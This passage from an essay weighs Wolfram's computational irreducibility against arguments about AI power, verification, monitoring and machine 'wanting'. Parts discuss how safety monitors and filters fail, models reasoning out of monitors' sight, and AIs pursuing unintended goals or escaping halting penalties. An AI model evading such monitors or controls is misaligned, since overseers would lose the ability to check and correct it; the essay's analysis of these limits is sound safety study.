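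Chess is also unusual because it has no dice or hidden information, and both sides know every legal move. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, grants that a novice who can't imagine what moves a strong chess program will make still knows that it won't knock over the board. In the wider world, nobody can list the available moves. He thinks this favors the more intelligent side, which will find options the other side never thought of. That seems right, but the wider world also contains many things that no amount of skill can control.

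Breaking into a computer network is fairly close to chess. Success is clearly defined, attackers learn quickly whether an attempt worked, and the more skilled side has a large advantage. The weather is at the other extreme because it is chaotic. *The Structure of Opacity*, an essay on the limits of prediction, cites the physicist Michael Berry's argument that molecules in a box of gas are sensitive even to the gravitational pull of one electron at the edge of the observable universe. Superior intelligence would not help there because nobody could measure the starting state precisely enough.

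Markets fall in between. A trader with a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet at even odds has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 equal bets, although nobody can predict which bets will win. As in chess, a small edge makes the overall result foreseeable. But this holds only if the bets are independent and the edge lasts. In real markets, other traders copy a successful method until it stops paying, and one very large loss can force the trader to stop.

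Much therefore depends on how a struggle between an AI and humanity would be structured. If the AI had to win all of ten separate contests, a 91 per cent chance in each would give it only a 39 per cent chance overall, and a 99 per cent chance in each would give it 90 per cent. If instead it could fail and try again, even a 10 per cent chance per attempt would give it an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Neither Yudkowsky's comparison with a single game nor irreducibility settles how the struggle would be structured.

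### Irreducibility as a ceiling on an AI's power

Wolfram's other argument concerns what the AI itself can foresee, rather than what observers can. If the world is irreducible, the AI cannot use calculation to get whatever it wants, because it too has to wait and see how things turn out. The physicist Brian Keating, introducing an interview with Wolfram, described this as a ceiling on intelligence.

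The Principle of Computational Equivalence, however, concerns how sophisticated computations are, not how fast they run. A laptop and a person with squared paper can both run Rule 30, and neither has a known shortcut, but the laptop will finish row 10,000 while the person is still near the top of the page. In a conflict with people, an AI would need to stay ahead of them, which it could do without finding shortcuts through irreducible computations.

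Chess programs play far better than any human, even though perfect play is out of reach. To win, they only have to find better moves than their opponents do. Nobody knows a practical way to play chess perfectly, and for chess on larger and larger boards, there is a proof that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board.

An agent can also act well without forecasting much. The friend on the way to the airport doesn't predict every traffic light. He looks at each one when he reaches it, and takes another road if the usual one is closed. Irreducibility rules out a complete plan made in advance, but someone who keeps adjusting seldom needs one. It matters most when an agent gets a single attempt and learns the result too late to change anything.

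Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) raised a more specific doubt about the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In chess, exponential increases in the input bring only linear improvements in play. If designing machines is like chess, and intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional to log *I*, then after a time *T* it will have grown roughly as *T* log *T*. This is barely faster than linear growth, so there will be no explosion.

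That is a better argument for a ceiling than irreducibility alone, because it gives a rate at which returns fall. Princeton CITP admits that nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess in this respect. Even if it is, slow growth on a rating scale can be decisive. Ten gains of 40 points each raise a player's expected score against a former equal from 0.5 to 0.91.

### What Wolfram expected of AI in science

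*Can AI Solve Science?* tests this limit with experiments. In the most relevant one, Wolfram trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers to continue the pattern of a cellular automaton. He gave it 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, showing it the top half of the pattern and scoring its guess at the bottom half. The network mostly got simple behaviour right, but its guesses at complicated behaviour were only vaguely right, with the details wrong. More training helped, but he thought the improvement had nearly stopped. The error had fallen in sudden jumps during training, though, and he could not rule out more of them.

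The experiment shows that this network found no shortcut good enough to get the details right. It is weak evidence about AI in general, because the network was small and Wolfram did not let it run the rule. He says that an AI that ran the rule could predict everything, though with great computational effort. If so, an AI with access to a computer could make these predictions at least as well as a scientist with one.

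The essay concludes more broadly that AI will never completely solve science, because there will always be more to discover. If irreducibility is as common as Wolfram thinks, this is right, but it puts no upper limit on how much an AI can discover. Wolfram had noticed a related gap in the argument in his 2023 essay on AI and human history, where he wrote that there would always be more computations to do, but that people might not care about the ones that remained, and AI might automate everything they did care about.

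Wolfram was more definite in an October 2025 livestream, calling irreducibility the main obstacle to a breakthrough that would let AI immediately do all of mathematics and science. He thought language models roughly reproduce what people can do off the top of their heads, and he saw little evidence that they would get much stronger. Another reason for his doubt was that the more irreducible computation a system carries out, the harder it is to predict what a small change to it will do, so "what computes more is harder to train". But he acknowledged that machine learning had previously advanced in steps whose timing nobody could have predicted.

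### What AI then did in mathematics

Events the following year counted against the weaker half of that forecast. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, one of more than a thousand collected by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Nature reported that the strategy surprised specialists, one of whom drew an analogy with chess. As in the drive to the airport, Price knew the goal but the experts did not foresee the route. The comparison is only partial, because nobody could have been confident beforehand that the AI would solve the problem.

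In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists further results from the next few weeks, including refutations of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an internal version of its next model, Astra. It estimated that processing the text needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

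None of this contradicts irreducibility, which does not imply that any particular theorem is hard to prove. A proof is an example of a pocket of reducibility, since a few pages can settle infinitely many cases that no computer could check one by one. A refutation may need only one counterexample, which can be very hard to find but easy to verify. In a livestream in April 2026, Wolfram compared searching for a proof to trying puzzle pieces to see whether they fit. Irreducibility doesn't rule out getting better at choosing which pieces to try.

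A limit like Wolfram's has been proved in mathematics. In any standard formal system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no computable formula can give, from the length of a statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could try every proof up to that length and so decide whether the statement has a proof, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do in general. Some short theorems therefore have shortest proofs of enormous length, and an AI would be as helpless with those as anyone else. The results of 2026 suggest that mathematicians had no good way of telling how many of the problems people care about belong to that group. One problem had stayed open for 153 years, but that was little evidence of how much computation it needed.

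The results show that AI can find pockets of reducibility that people had missed, some of them with few resources. *Can AI Solve Science?* had predicted that AI would offer streamlined ways to find certain kinds of pocket. Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, traces such work back to experiments in geometry and theoretical physics in 2017, and describes machine learning as a way of detecting patterns across the mathematical sciences. It is harder to judge from a list of successes how many pockets remain, because OpenAI called its ten results a selection and failed attempts are rarely reported.

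A fast formula for the centre column of Rule 30 would count against Wolfram, because it would show that his favourite example is reducible. So would a proof that P = NC, which would give parallel computers a fast way to predict Rule 110. Even then, his general conjecture about complicated processes could still hold in other cases.

Wolfram has become more positive about AI in mathematics, though his basic view has not changed. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (Wolfram, September 2026), he calls AI "unquestionably useful". He writes that people have typically read hundreds of papers, while AI systems have in effect read millions and can try very many combinations of known results with little effort. He compares this with 1988, when Mathematica automated symbolic integration and some people expected it to make mathematics pointless. In his view, it raised the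 level of mathematics that people could do. But he stresses that AI is limited because great mathematics depends above all on the questions it asks, and human imagination guides the choice of those questions.

This may well be right about why people do mathematics, but it offers little reassurance about a dangerous AI. A system that wanted to break into a bank's computers or design a pathogen would already have its question and would need only the ability to answer it.

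Mathematics is also a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof in far less time than it takes to find one. In most of science the check is an experiment, which takes as long as the natural process being tested, so irreducibility is a stronger constraint there. An AI that designed a drug in an afternoon would still have to wait months to see how the drug affected patients, unless it found a pocket of reducibility in human biology that let it skip part of the trial.

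## Does irreducibility make AI impossible to control?

People could control an AI without predicting everything it does if they could rule out the few outcomes they most fear. Wolfram doubts that anyone could do this for a really powerful system. Machine Learning Street Talk lists AI safety and predictability in complex systems as the topic of the recording from 2:29 to 2:50. Wolfram set out the full argument in his March 2023 essay on AI and human history. He presumably still stands by it, since the Wolfram Library Archive lists an e-book edition with a 2026 copyright date.

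### Capability against predictability

Engineers usually control machines by building them from parts whose behaviour they can predict, and programmers write most software the same way, line by line. Nobody designs a trained network this way. Wolfram thinks that although such a network has learnt its behaviour from human examples, it still has the potential "wildness" of any other computational system.

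His argument then has four steps:

1. By the Principle of Computational Equivalence, an AI that makes full use of its computing power is as sophisticated as anyone trying to predict it.
2. It is therefore irreducible.
3. A guarantee that it will "never do anything bad" would have to cover every situation it could meet. Rules written in advance cannot provide this, because working out everything the rules lead to is itself an irreducible computation.
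4. The only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, which means giving up "the full power of computation".

The third step is meant to cover every way of instructing an AI. If people teach it by example, it has to extrapolate, and nobody can be sure how. If they specify what they want in a precise language, they can at least read the specification, but they can't foresee all its consequences. Tests cover only the situations the testers tried, and Wolfram asks what an AI in charge would do after an earthquake unlike any before. Looking inside the machine afterwards might not help much, because there may be no true explanation of why it acted that is shorter than the whole computation.

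Wolfram still recommends writing rules. His "AI constitution" would state principles in a precise computational language, with neural networks interpreting terms too fuzzy to define. He thinks no theory can determine which principles it should contain, and he expects different groups to want different ones. He compares the principles to mathematical axioms, which by Gödel's theorem cannot settle every question. People patch the gaps in human legal systems, but AIs running everything autonomously would have no way of recognising a bad result as a bug. That is a good reason to let people amend the constitution, and irreducibility does not prevent them from doing so.

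Wolfram finds the situation tolerable mainly because people have always lived with something like it. The weather is irreducible too, so people predict some of it and prepare for the rest. He expects a "civilization of AIs" to operate alongside humanity much as nature does, with occasional surprises comparable to a hurricane or an ice age, and he advises building human civilisation so that such surprises don't fundamentally matter. He adds that nobody can prove a human leader won't do something crazy either, though people take some comfort from knowing the leader would also feel the effects. He sees limits to the comparison with nature, because humans evolved alongside it for billions of years, whereas AI is new, and AIs that learn from human behaviour might pick up a "drive to win", perhaps against people.

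By Wolfram's account, the trade-off hardly applied to ChatGPT in 2023. Data pass through the network once for each piece of text it generates, and a computation that shallow can't be irreducible. Feeding the text back in probably makes any computation possible in principle, but he thought ChatGPT made little use of this in practice. In his October 2025 livestream, he still held that language models, like people, can't run code in their heads, though they can call an outside program to run it. An AI agent that writes programs, runs them and acts on the results is therefore much closer to the kind of system his argument describes.

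### The opposite conclusion

Yudkowsky could accept all four steps and conclude that nobody should build such a system. His call for a moratorium did not depend on irreducibility, but a proof that people cannot vet powerful AI would strengthen it. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who presented unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety, argues this way. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he says people could not control a general superintelligence. He compares the task to building a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever hacks it. He wants a permanent ban and considers a pause insufficient. Yudkowsky's position seems less absolute, since he hopes smarter people might one day solve the problem.

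Wolfram differs from both men in assuming that humanity would survive the surprises. Waiting to see what happens is a sensible policy towards hurricanes, which do limited damage and leave survivors to rebuild, but a terrible one if the first large surprise could wipe out humanity. Irreducibility supports neither view, because it does not determine what the unpredicted behaviour will be like.

Wolfram has two further reasons for thinking that humans could survive AI's surprises. One is that nature seems to be in a rough equilibrium, and he expects AIs to reach one eventually. But most species that ever lived have gone extinct under nature's equilibrium, so it doesn't make any particular species very safe.

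His other reason is that irreducibility rules out a single "apex intelligence". He argues that for any achievement, some possible program does better. For any limit on running time, for example, some Turing machine runs longer before it stops. This is true of the infinite collection of possible programs, but people have to deal only with the finite number that exist, and one of those can be the best, just as any finite list of numbers has a largest member. An AI could also dominate the others without being best at everything. Wolfram expects a balanced "ecosystem" of AIs in the end, but concedes that the present tendency to centralise AI could be dangerous before then.

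### What no checker can do

Rice's theorem, from computer science, seems to support the third step of Wolfram's argument. It covers yes-or-no questions about what programs do, rather than how their code looks. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. Examples include whether a program ever prints the letter X and whether an AI ever takes a forbidden action.

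The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Turing showed that no algorithm can answer it in every case. Now suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain forbidden word. Take any program *M* and any input *i*, and write a new program *Q* that does two things:

1. Run *M* on *i*, with all printing switched off.
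2. If that run stops, print the forbidden word.

*Q* prints the word if *M* stops on *i*, and otherwise prints nothing. The checker's answer for *Q* would therefore solve the halting problem for *M* and *i*. No algorithm can do this for every *M* and *i*, so the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for any other question of this kind if, in the second step, *Q* instead imitates a program for which the answer differs from the answer for a program that runs forever and does nothing.

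Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to them. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states and must eventually stop or repeat itself. This helps little in practice, since a single megabit allows 2^1,000,000 states. *Free Agency and Determinism* describes Seth Lloyd's version of the argument for limited time. A program can predict every decision made within a time *T*, but any general method must take longer than *T* in some cases, much as in the time hierarchy theorem.

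Irreducibility does not imply Wolfram's stronger claim that, for any realistic definition of "crazy", nobody could prove that an AI will never do anything crazy. Suppose a controller runs Rule 30 from a single black cell, and opens a valve to 40 per cent when the centre cell is white and to 60 per cent when it is black. Nobody knows a shortcut for working out the valve's setting at step one billion, but the code shows that the valve will never open fully. Wolfram allows for certainty about particular reducible features, and this is one of them. The controller performs the full irreducible computation, and the guarantee comes from limiting what it can do with the result. Such limits may make an AI less useful, so there is still a trade-off, but it is between safety and freedom of action.

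### Building a system with a proved property

Rice's theorem does not stop engineers from proving that a particular program is safe. It also does not rule out a checker that may answer "don't know". Such a checker can approve only the programs it has proved safe and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. Engineers can then rewrite a rejected program until the checker can prove it safe.

The operating-system kernel seL4 is a well-known example. A kernel is the core program that decides which other programs may use the memory and processor. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet its specification, assuming among other things that the hardware works correctly. The proof took about 20 person-years. This kind of work may now be getting easier. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, Anthropic announces research on how language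 models make such verification feasible at a much larger scale.

A trained network is much harder to verify than seL4, whose developers designed the code and the proof together, because nobody writes the network's weights to meet a specification. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal on networks that pass data in one direction, from input to output. Deciding whether such a network has a given alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable. Both results concern the worst case, and the paper accepts that narrower alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

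Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, think AI should be built from proved parts. They assume that someone has already specified what people want as a judge, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns true or false. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that could tell, for every possible AI, whether the judge would approve all its outputs, but it doesn't rule out proving this for particular AIs. Engineers could start with a few parts that provably satisfy the judge and combine them in ways that preserve this property, which would let them build an unlimited number of AIs that satisfy it too.

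An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation and always stops, so in principle one could check it on every input. But an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values. A prompt of 100 characters at 8 bits each has about 10^241, too many for any computer to check.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the network's answers. The judge checks each answer the network computes, and if the judge rejects it, the system gives a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. For every input, the system then gives an answer the judge accepts, whatever goes on inside the network.

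This works only if the network finishes. An agent that keeps calling a language model until its task is done may never finish, and then the judge has no final output to examine. The simplest remedy is a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest making continued operation unattractive to the AI, through a utility function such as

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *α*e^(*βt*),

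where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, *t* is the time spent, and *α* and *β* set the size and growth of the penalty. If the largest possible reward is 100, *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1 per minute, the penalty exceeds every reward after about 46 minutes. But this stops the AI only if it really pursues *U*, and the paper's main concern is an AI that pursues something other than what its makers specified. A counter that the AI can't change is safer.

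Melo and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an AI to halt makes its alignment decidable but does not make it aligned. An AI could still do serious harm before the counter runs out. They also acknowledge that they restate established theorems and offer no experiment.

A larger difficulty is that the judge would have to predict what will happen when someone acts on an output, such as the design of a molecule or a message to an official. The world outside may be irreducible even if the AI is not, so Wolfram's argument is stronger here than it is against proofs about programs. The proof guarantees only that the judge approved the output, which could still be harmful. Existing filters also have more ordinary weaknesses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which classifiers meant to catch malicious instructions did little better than chance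 on attacks that manipulate the context.

### Many agents in place of one aligned agent

Hector Zenil and his colleagues draw a different lesson from the same theorems. Their preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2025) assumes that any general AI must be a universal computer and concludes that full alignment is impossible. The proof describes an AI agent that simulates a Turing machine. The agent's answers settle if the machine halts and keep changing if it doesn't, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether such an agent's answers will settle. The preprint extends this result to any language-model agent and infers that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible too.

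The proof gives no reason to stop trying to align a particular system, because a limit on the whole class of agents does not necessarily apply to each one. Settling down is also different from being aligned, since an agent could settle on a harmful answer or alternate forever between two harmless ones.

The group proposes competing agents with different goals instead of full alignment, so that none can dominate. This resembles Wolfram's ecosystem of AIs. If the agents are independent, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. With five agents and a 10 per cent chance for each, it is one in 100,000. But on the same assumptions, the chance that at least one turns harmful is 41 per cent, so variety helps only if the other agents can restrain that one. Independence is also doubtful, and the group itself suggests that shared biases in the training data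 may explain similarities between the models it tested.

The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026), reports an experiment with ten debates on ethical questions, including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth. The researchers held each debate once among proprietary models such as ChatGPT, with a human expert as provocateur, and once among open models, with Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama as provocateurs. A debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. Software converted the 1,029 comments into numbers representing their meaning and grouped similar ones. The open models produced more than twelve clusters of opinion, compared with at most five for the proprietary models, and changed their opinions much more often.

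The cause of the difference is hard to identify because the two groups had different models and provocateurs, and the open group had two provocateurs while the proprietary group had one. According to the preprint, the second provocateur probably accounts for some of the open group's greater variability. Meta's LLaMA was in the proprietary group, although the preprint also lists a version of it as an open model.

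Even a clean result would not show that variety makes AI safer, because the agents only exchanged comments about ethics and none had to prevent another from causing harm. Agents that are easy to influence can also be drawn towards extreme positions. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs, whose job was to argue against human-centred values and propose extreme solutions.

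### How much researchers can read in a trained network

People might also control an AI without proof if they could see what it was about to do. Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal activity, and for years many of them hoped for a complete account. Two leading teams have since changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

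Wolfram warns that there may be no simple story about why an AI did something, but if so, irreducibility is probably not the reason. By his own account, a single pass through a network is too shallow to be irreducible, and a computer can run one very quickly. But the pass consists of billions of operations on unlabeled numbers, so people can easily compute the result without understanding it in human terms. Better tools could improve their understanding even if irreducibility is as common as Wolfram thinks.

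Researchers can already partly read a network's internal activity. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a network is representing at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each internal number changed slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many texts. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent "Texas" before answering "Austin", and a good lens would detect this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by sorting the internal activity into clusters, fitting a separate table to each and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new lens revealed such intermediate steps more reliably, though they present the result as preliminary.

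Readings like these are pockets of reducibility, since they pick out a few meaningful features from a computation that is too large to follow. They can be useful without running ahead of the AI. Whoever controls the computer can pause the AI before each action, read what they can and block the action if it looks dangerous. Irreducibility means that nobody can know the result before the computation has run, but people can still hold the result back until they have checked it. Pausing for these checks slows the AI down, which companies may be unwilling to accept.

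Monitoring also has to remain effective as models change. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and Lindsey worries that this text will become less informative as more of the reasoning happens internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on internal activity in its products, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. How reliable they would have to be depends on the danger. A monitor that missed one harmful plan in a hundred would catch nearly all everyday misbehaviour, but over a hundred independent attempts at something catastrophic, it would have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least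 one.

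## What does it mean to say that a machine wants something?

A monitor that looks for harmful plans is useful only if the AI has something like plans, and Wolfram wanted to know what that could mean. According to a summary of Tenobrus's live notes, Wolfram's questions included what it means for X to want Y and whether water wants to fall down.

### Purpose and mechanism

We can explain a stream teleologically, by its purpose, and say that the water is trying to reach the sea, or mechanistically, and say that gravity pulls the water down and the ground pushes back. Machine Learning Street Talk titles the part of the recording from 1:48 to 2:09 "Teleological vs Mechanistic Explanations of AI Behavior". Wolfram argued that any behaviour can be described in both ways. If so, describing an AI in terms of purposes does not show that it has them.

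He also worried about anthropomorphism, or attributing human thoughts and feelings to other things. According to *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, he began with this worry and with fine points about the word "wanting", and only later moved to a more abstract discussion of steering towards goals. The engineer Eric Drexler (2025) is similarly cautious. His *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* starts from the fact that every intelligence people have known arose through biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence. In animals, wanting comes with hunger, fear and a drive to survive, but a machine that wants something need not have any of these.

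Yudkowsky treats the statement that X is trying for Y as a prediction of where X will end up, but not of the steps it will take. His forecast that his friend would reach the airport is a prediction of the same kind. The statement doesn't describe an experience inside X, so it could be true of a machine that feels nothing.

### What happens when the path is blocked

The psychologist William James proposed a way to tell the two cases apart in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If nothing is in the way, iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and Romeo moves straight towards Juliet. When a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it for ever, but when a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo keeps the same goal and changes his path, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing interferes. James made the same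 point with air bubbles, which rise through water but stay under an upturned jar, although a short detour downwards would free them.

Half a century later, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave a mechanical account of Romeo's side of the contrast. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) identified this kind of purpose with negative feedback, in which a system detects how far it is from its goal and uses that error to correct its course, as a homing torpedo does. A clock lacks this kind of purpose, even though somebody built it for a reason, because its movement does not aim at any final state. The paper also distinguished simple correction from prediction, which a cat uses when it runs to where a mouse is going to be.

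The philosopher Daniel Dennett shifted attention from the system to the person predicting it. A person can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would then do. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance, and he thinks people are justified in taking it when it helps them predict. In his example, someone who supposes that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world will correctly predict that it won't move, but the desire adds nothing because everyone already knew that lecterns stay put.

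Water meets these standards poorly. A stream gets round a boulder, much as Romeo makes his detour, but it responds only to the slope and pressure at each spot. In a hollow high on a mountain it forms a lake and stays there, even if the far side of the rim leads straight down to the sea. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains that if an object rolling down a mountain kept changing course to avoid high ravines where it would get stuck, they would start to say that it behaved as if it "wanted" to be lower. Water has no such feedback about its distance from the sea. The idea that water "wants to be low" also wrongly predicts that it will leave the mountain hollow, while the local slope and pressure correctly predict that it will stay.

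The thermostat in Yudkowsky and Soares's example does a little better. It turns on the heating below 70°F and the cooling above 74°F. If someone opens a window in winter, the heater runs longer until the house is warm again. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, but it copes with only one kind of obstacle. If the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running, and nothing in the thermostat detects that the reading should have risen. The intentional stance works on a thermostat, but a description of its switch is just as short and also predicts this failure.

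When an opponent blocks a chess program's plan, the program finds a detour by searching the possible continuations from the new position and picking another plan. On the board, then, it behaves like Romeo, but it doesn't respond to obstacles outside the game, such as a power cut. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against attributing engineers' aims to a program just because they built it. Deep Blue's engineers wanted fame, promotion and scientific progress, while Deep Blue searched through chess moves and steered the game toward a win.

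A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next action, carries it out and feeds the result back in. If an agent is asked to repair a piece of software and its first repair fails, it can read the error message and try another. If a tool is missing, it can look for a substitute. It uses both feedback and prediction, and it can find detours that nobody listed in advance, so it passes James's test more broadly than a chess program does. But the end it pursues usually comes from the user's instruction and would change if the instruction did. So it is easier to say that an agent is trying to fix the software than to say what, if anything, it wants from one task to the next.

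### Wanting by degrees

These cases suggest that wanting is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Soares use animals as intermediate cases. A golden digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, checks inside, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again. He did this forty times, and she responded the same way each time. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped rechecking after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

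The first wasp seems to follow a script and the second to pursue an end. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can read a wasp's neurons well enough to know, and the second wasp may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes. Their main claim is that more general methods are useful because they work against more obstacles. A driver who has learnt the map, for example, can get round a closed road or plan a new trip, while one who has memorised a list of turns can make only one journey. Natural selection therefore kept adding a little more prediction and planning long before humans existed. They think that selection for success pushes AI in the same direction, though how this might happen in training is a separate question.

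The forum post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* states the claim more boldly, treating AI's weakness at long projects, such as novel large-scale engineering, and its apparent lack of desires as more or less the same fact. One commenter doubts this, arguing that a system might be very good at saying which action would produce the most X without wanting X in any behavioural sense. If asked about Y, it might apply the same skill to Y.

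The reply is right about a system that only answers questions. A long project also needs people or software to act on the answers, notice when an action has failed and ask again. Once they do, the whole arrangement steers towards X, but perhaps only because its user chose X. The link between capability and wanting therefore supports the view that a capable agent will steer hard towards something, but it doesn't yet show that the agent will have a goal of its own.

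### Measuring the size of the target

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a number for how hard a system steers. It requires a ranking of all possible outcomes by the system's preferences, and a baseline that says how likely each outcome would be without any steering. Let *p* be the share of possible outcomes, weighted by the baseline, that rank at least as high as the one the system reached. Then

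optimisation power = log₂(1/*p*) bits.

With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, reaching the best one gives *p* = 1/1,024 and a score of 10 bits. Reaching the eighth best gives *p* = 8/1,024 = 1/128, which is 7 bits. An outcome halfway down the ranking scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because real achievements are so improbable. A trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would come nowhere near producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

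Suppose that without a thermostat, the temperature of a house would be equally likely to fall in any of sixteen four-degree bands. A thermostat that keeps it between 70 and 74°F for one day then scores 4 bits. If the days are independent, doing so for 30 days scores 120 bits.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Water at the bottom of a valley scores high if the baseline spreads water evenly over all altitudes, but close to zero if the baseline already includes gravity, because the water is then where one would expect it to be. The formula therefore can't determine on its own whether water wants to fall, since someone has to decide beforehand what would have happened without any wanting.

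Commenters under the post found other gaps. One noted that the number doesn't account for how many attempts the system made, so a brute-force search scores as well as an insightful one. Another compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest of many hills. Finding the highest hill seems to need more skill, but the scores are equal if the two landscapes are the same size. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of finding it. He defines intelligence separately as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also takes into account the resources used and the range of domains.

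A third commenter objected to using the score as evidence that an optimiser is present. Suppose we know that any optimiser present would score at least 100 bits. An outcome worth exactly 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 times. The objection is correct, because the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimiser and without one. Estimating that requires some idea of what the suspected optimiser can do.

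### Can anyone read in a goal afterwards?

The formula also takes the system's preferences as given, and Wolfram's objection applies to that assumption. Yudkowsky himself asked how anyone could know, when 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, that no mind wanted exactly that string. If that string were the goal, the result would score 30 bits, the maximum.

His answer compares the lengths of messages. A message that simply lists the 30 flips takes 30 bits, one for each flip. Adding "a mind wanted the following string" makes the message longer, because it still has to include the string. The supposed goal also doesn't help predict the thirty-first flip.

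Attributing a goal to the thermostat, by contrast, shortens the record of the house's temperature and predicts new readings. A plain record of which of the sixteen bands the house was in on each of 30 days takes 120 bits. Suppose it takes 50 bits to explain that something holds the house in one band, and 4 more to say which band. The record then takes only 54 bits, and further days add nothing to it as long as the thermostat works.

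The number of bits needed to state a goal depends on the language used, so two people could disagree about whether a short record shows a goal. But their estimates can differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between their languages. If a goal saves bits every day, they will agree once the record is long enough.

Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description that leaves out purposes. If a coin always lands heads, we can say just that, without saying that it wants to. Water fails this condition too, because "water runs downhill until something stops it" is as short as any story about its desires and more accurate. The thermostat is a borderline case. A chess program's code is a complete mechanical description of it, but predicting a move from the code requires running it. He thinks talk of goals is most useful when people can disturb a system in so many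 ways that they can't predict its steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

Computational irreducibility supports Yudkowsky's argument about machine wanting. If no short description of a system's mechanism predicts where its steps lead, a correct statement of its goal may be the only short description that does.

Yudkowsky's answer concedes to Wolfram that whether to speak of wanting depends partly on the observer. He accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could treat a human brain as moving parts and never mention desires. But saying that a system wants something is still not arbitrary. For observers with human limits, which descriptions give good predictions is a matter of fact, and most of the goals that someone could read into a system afterwards are useless for prediction.

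### A mouse, some cheese and a definition

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a quantity a computer can calculate. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their first example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. It sees the cheese and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

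1. Choose a decision (left or right), an outcome that the decision affects (cheese or no cheese) and a goal (+1 for cheese, −1 for none).
2. For each success rate that a mouse could have, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Pick the behaviour from step 2 that best predicts the real mouse.
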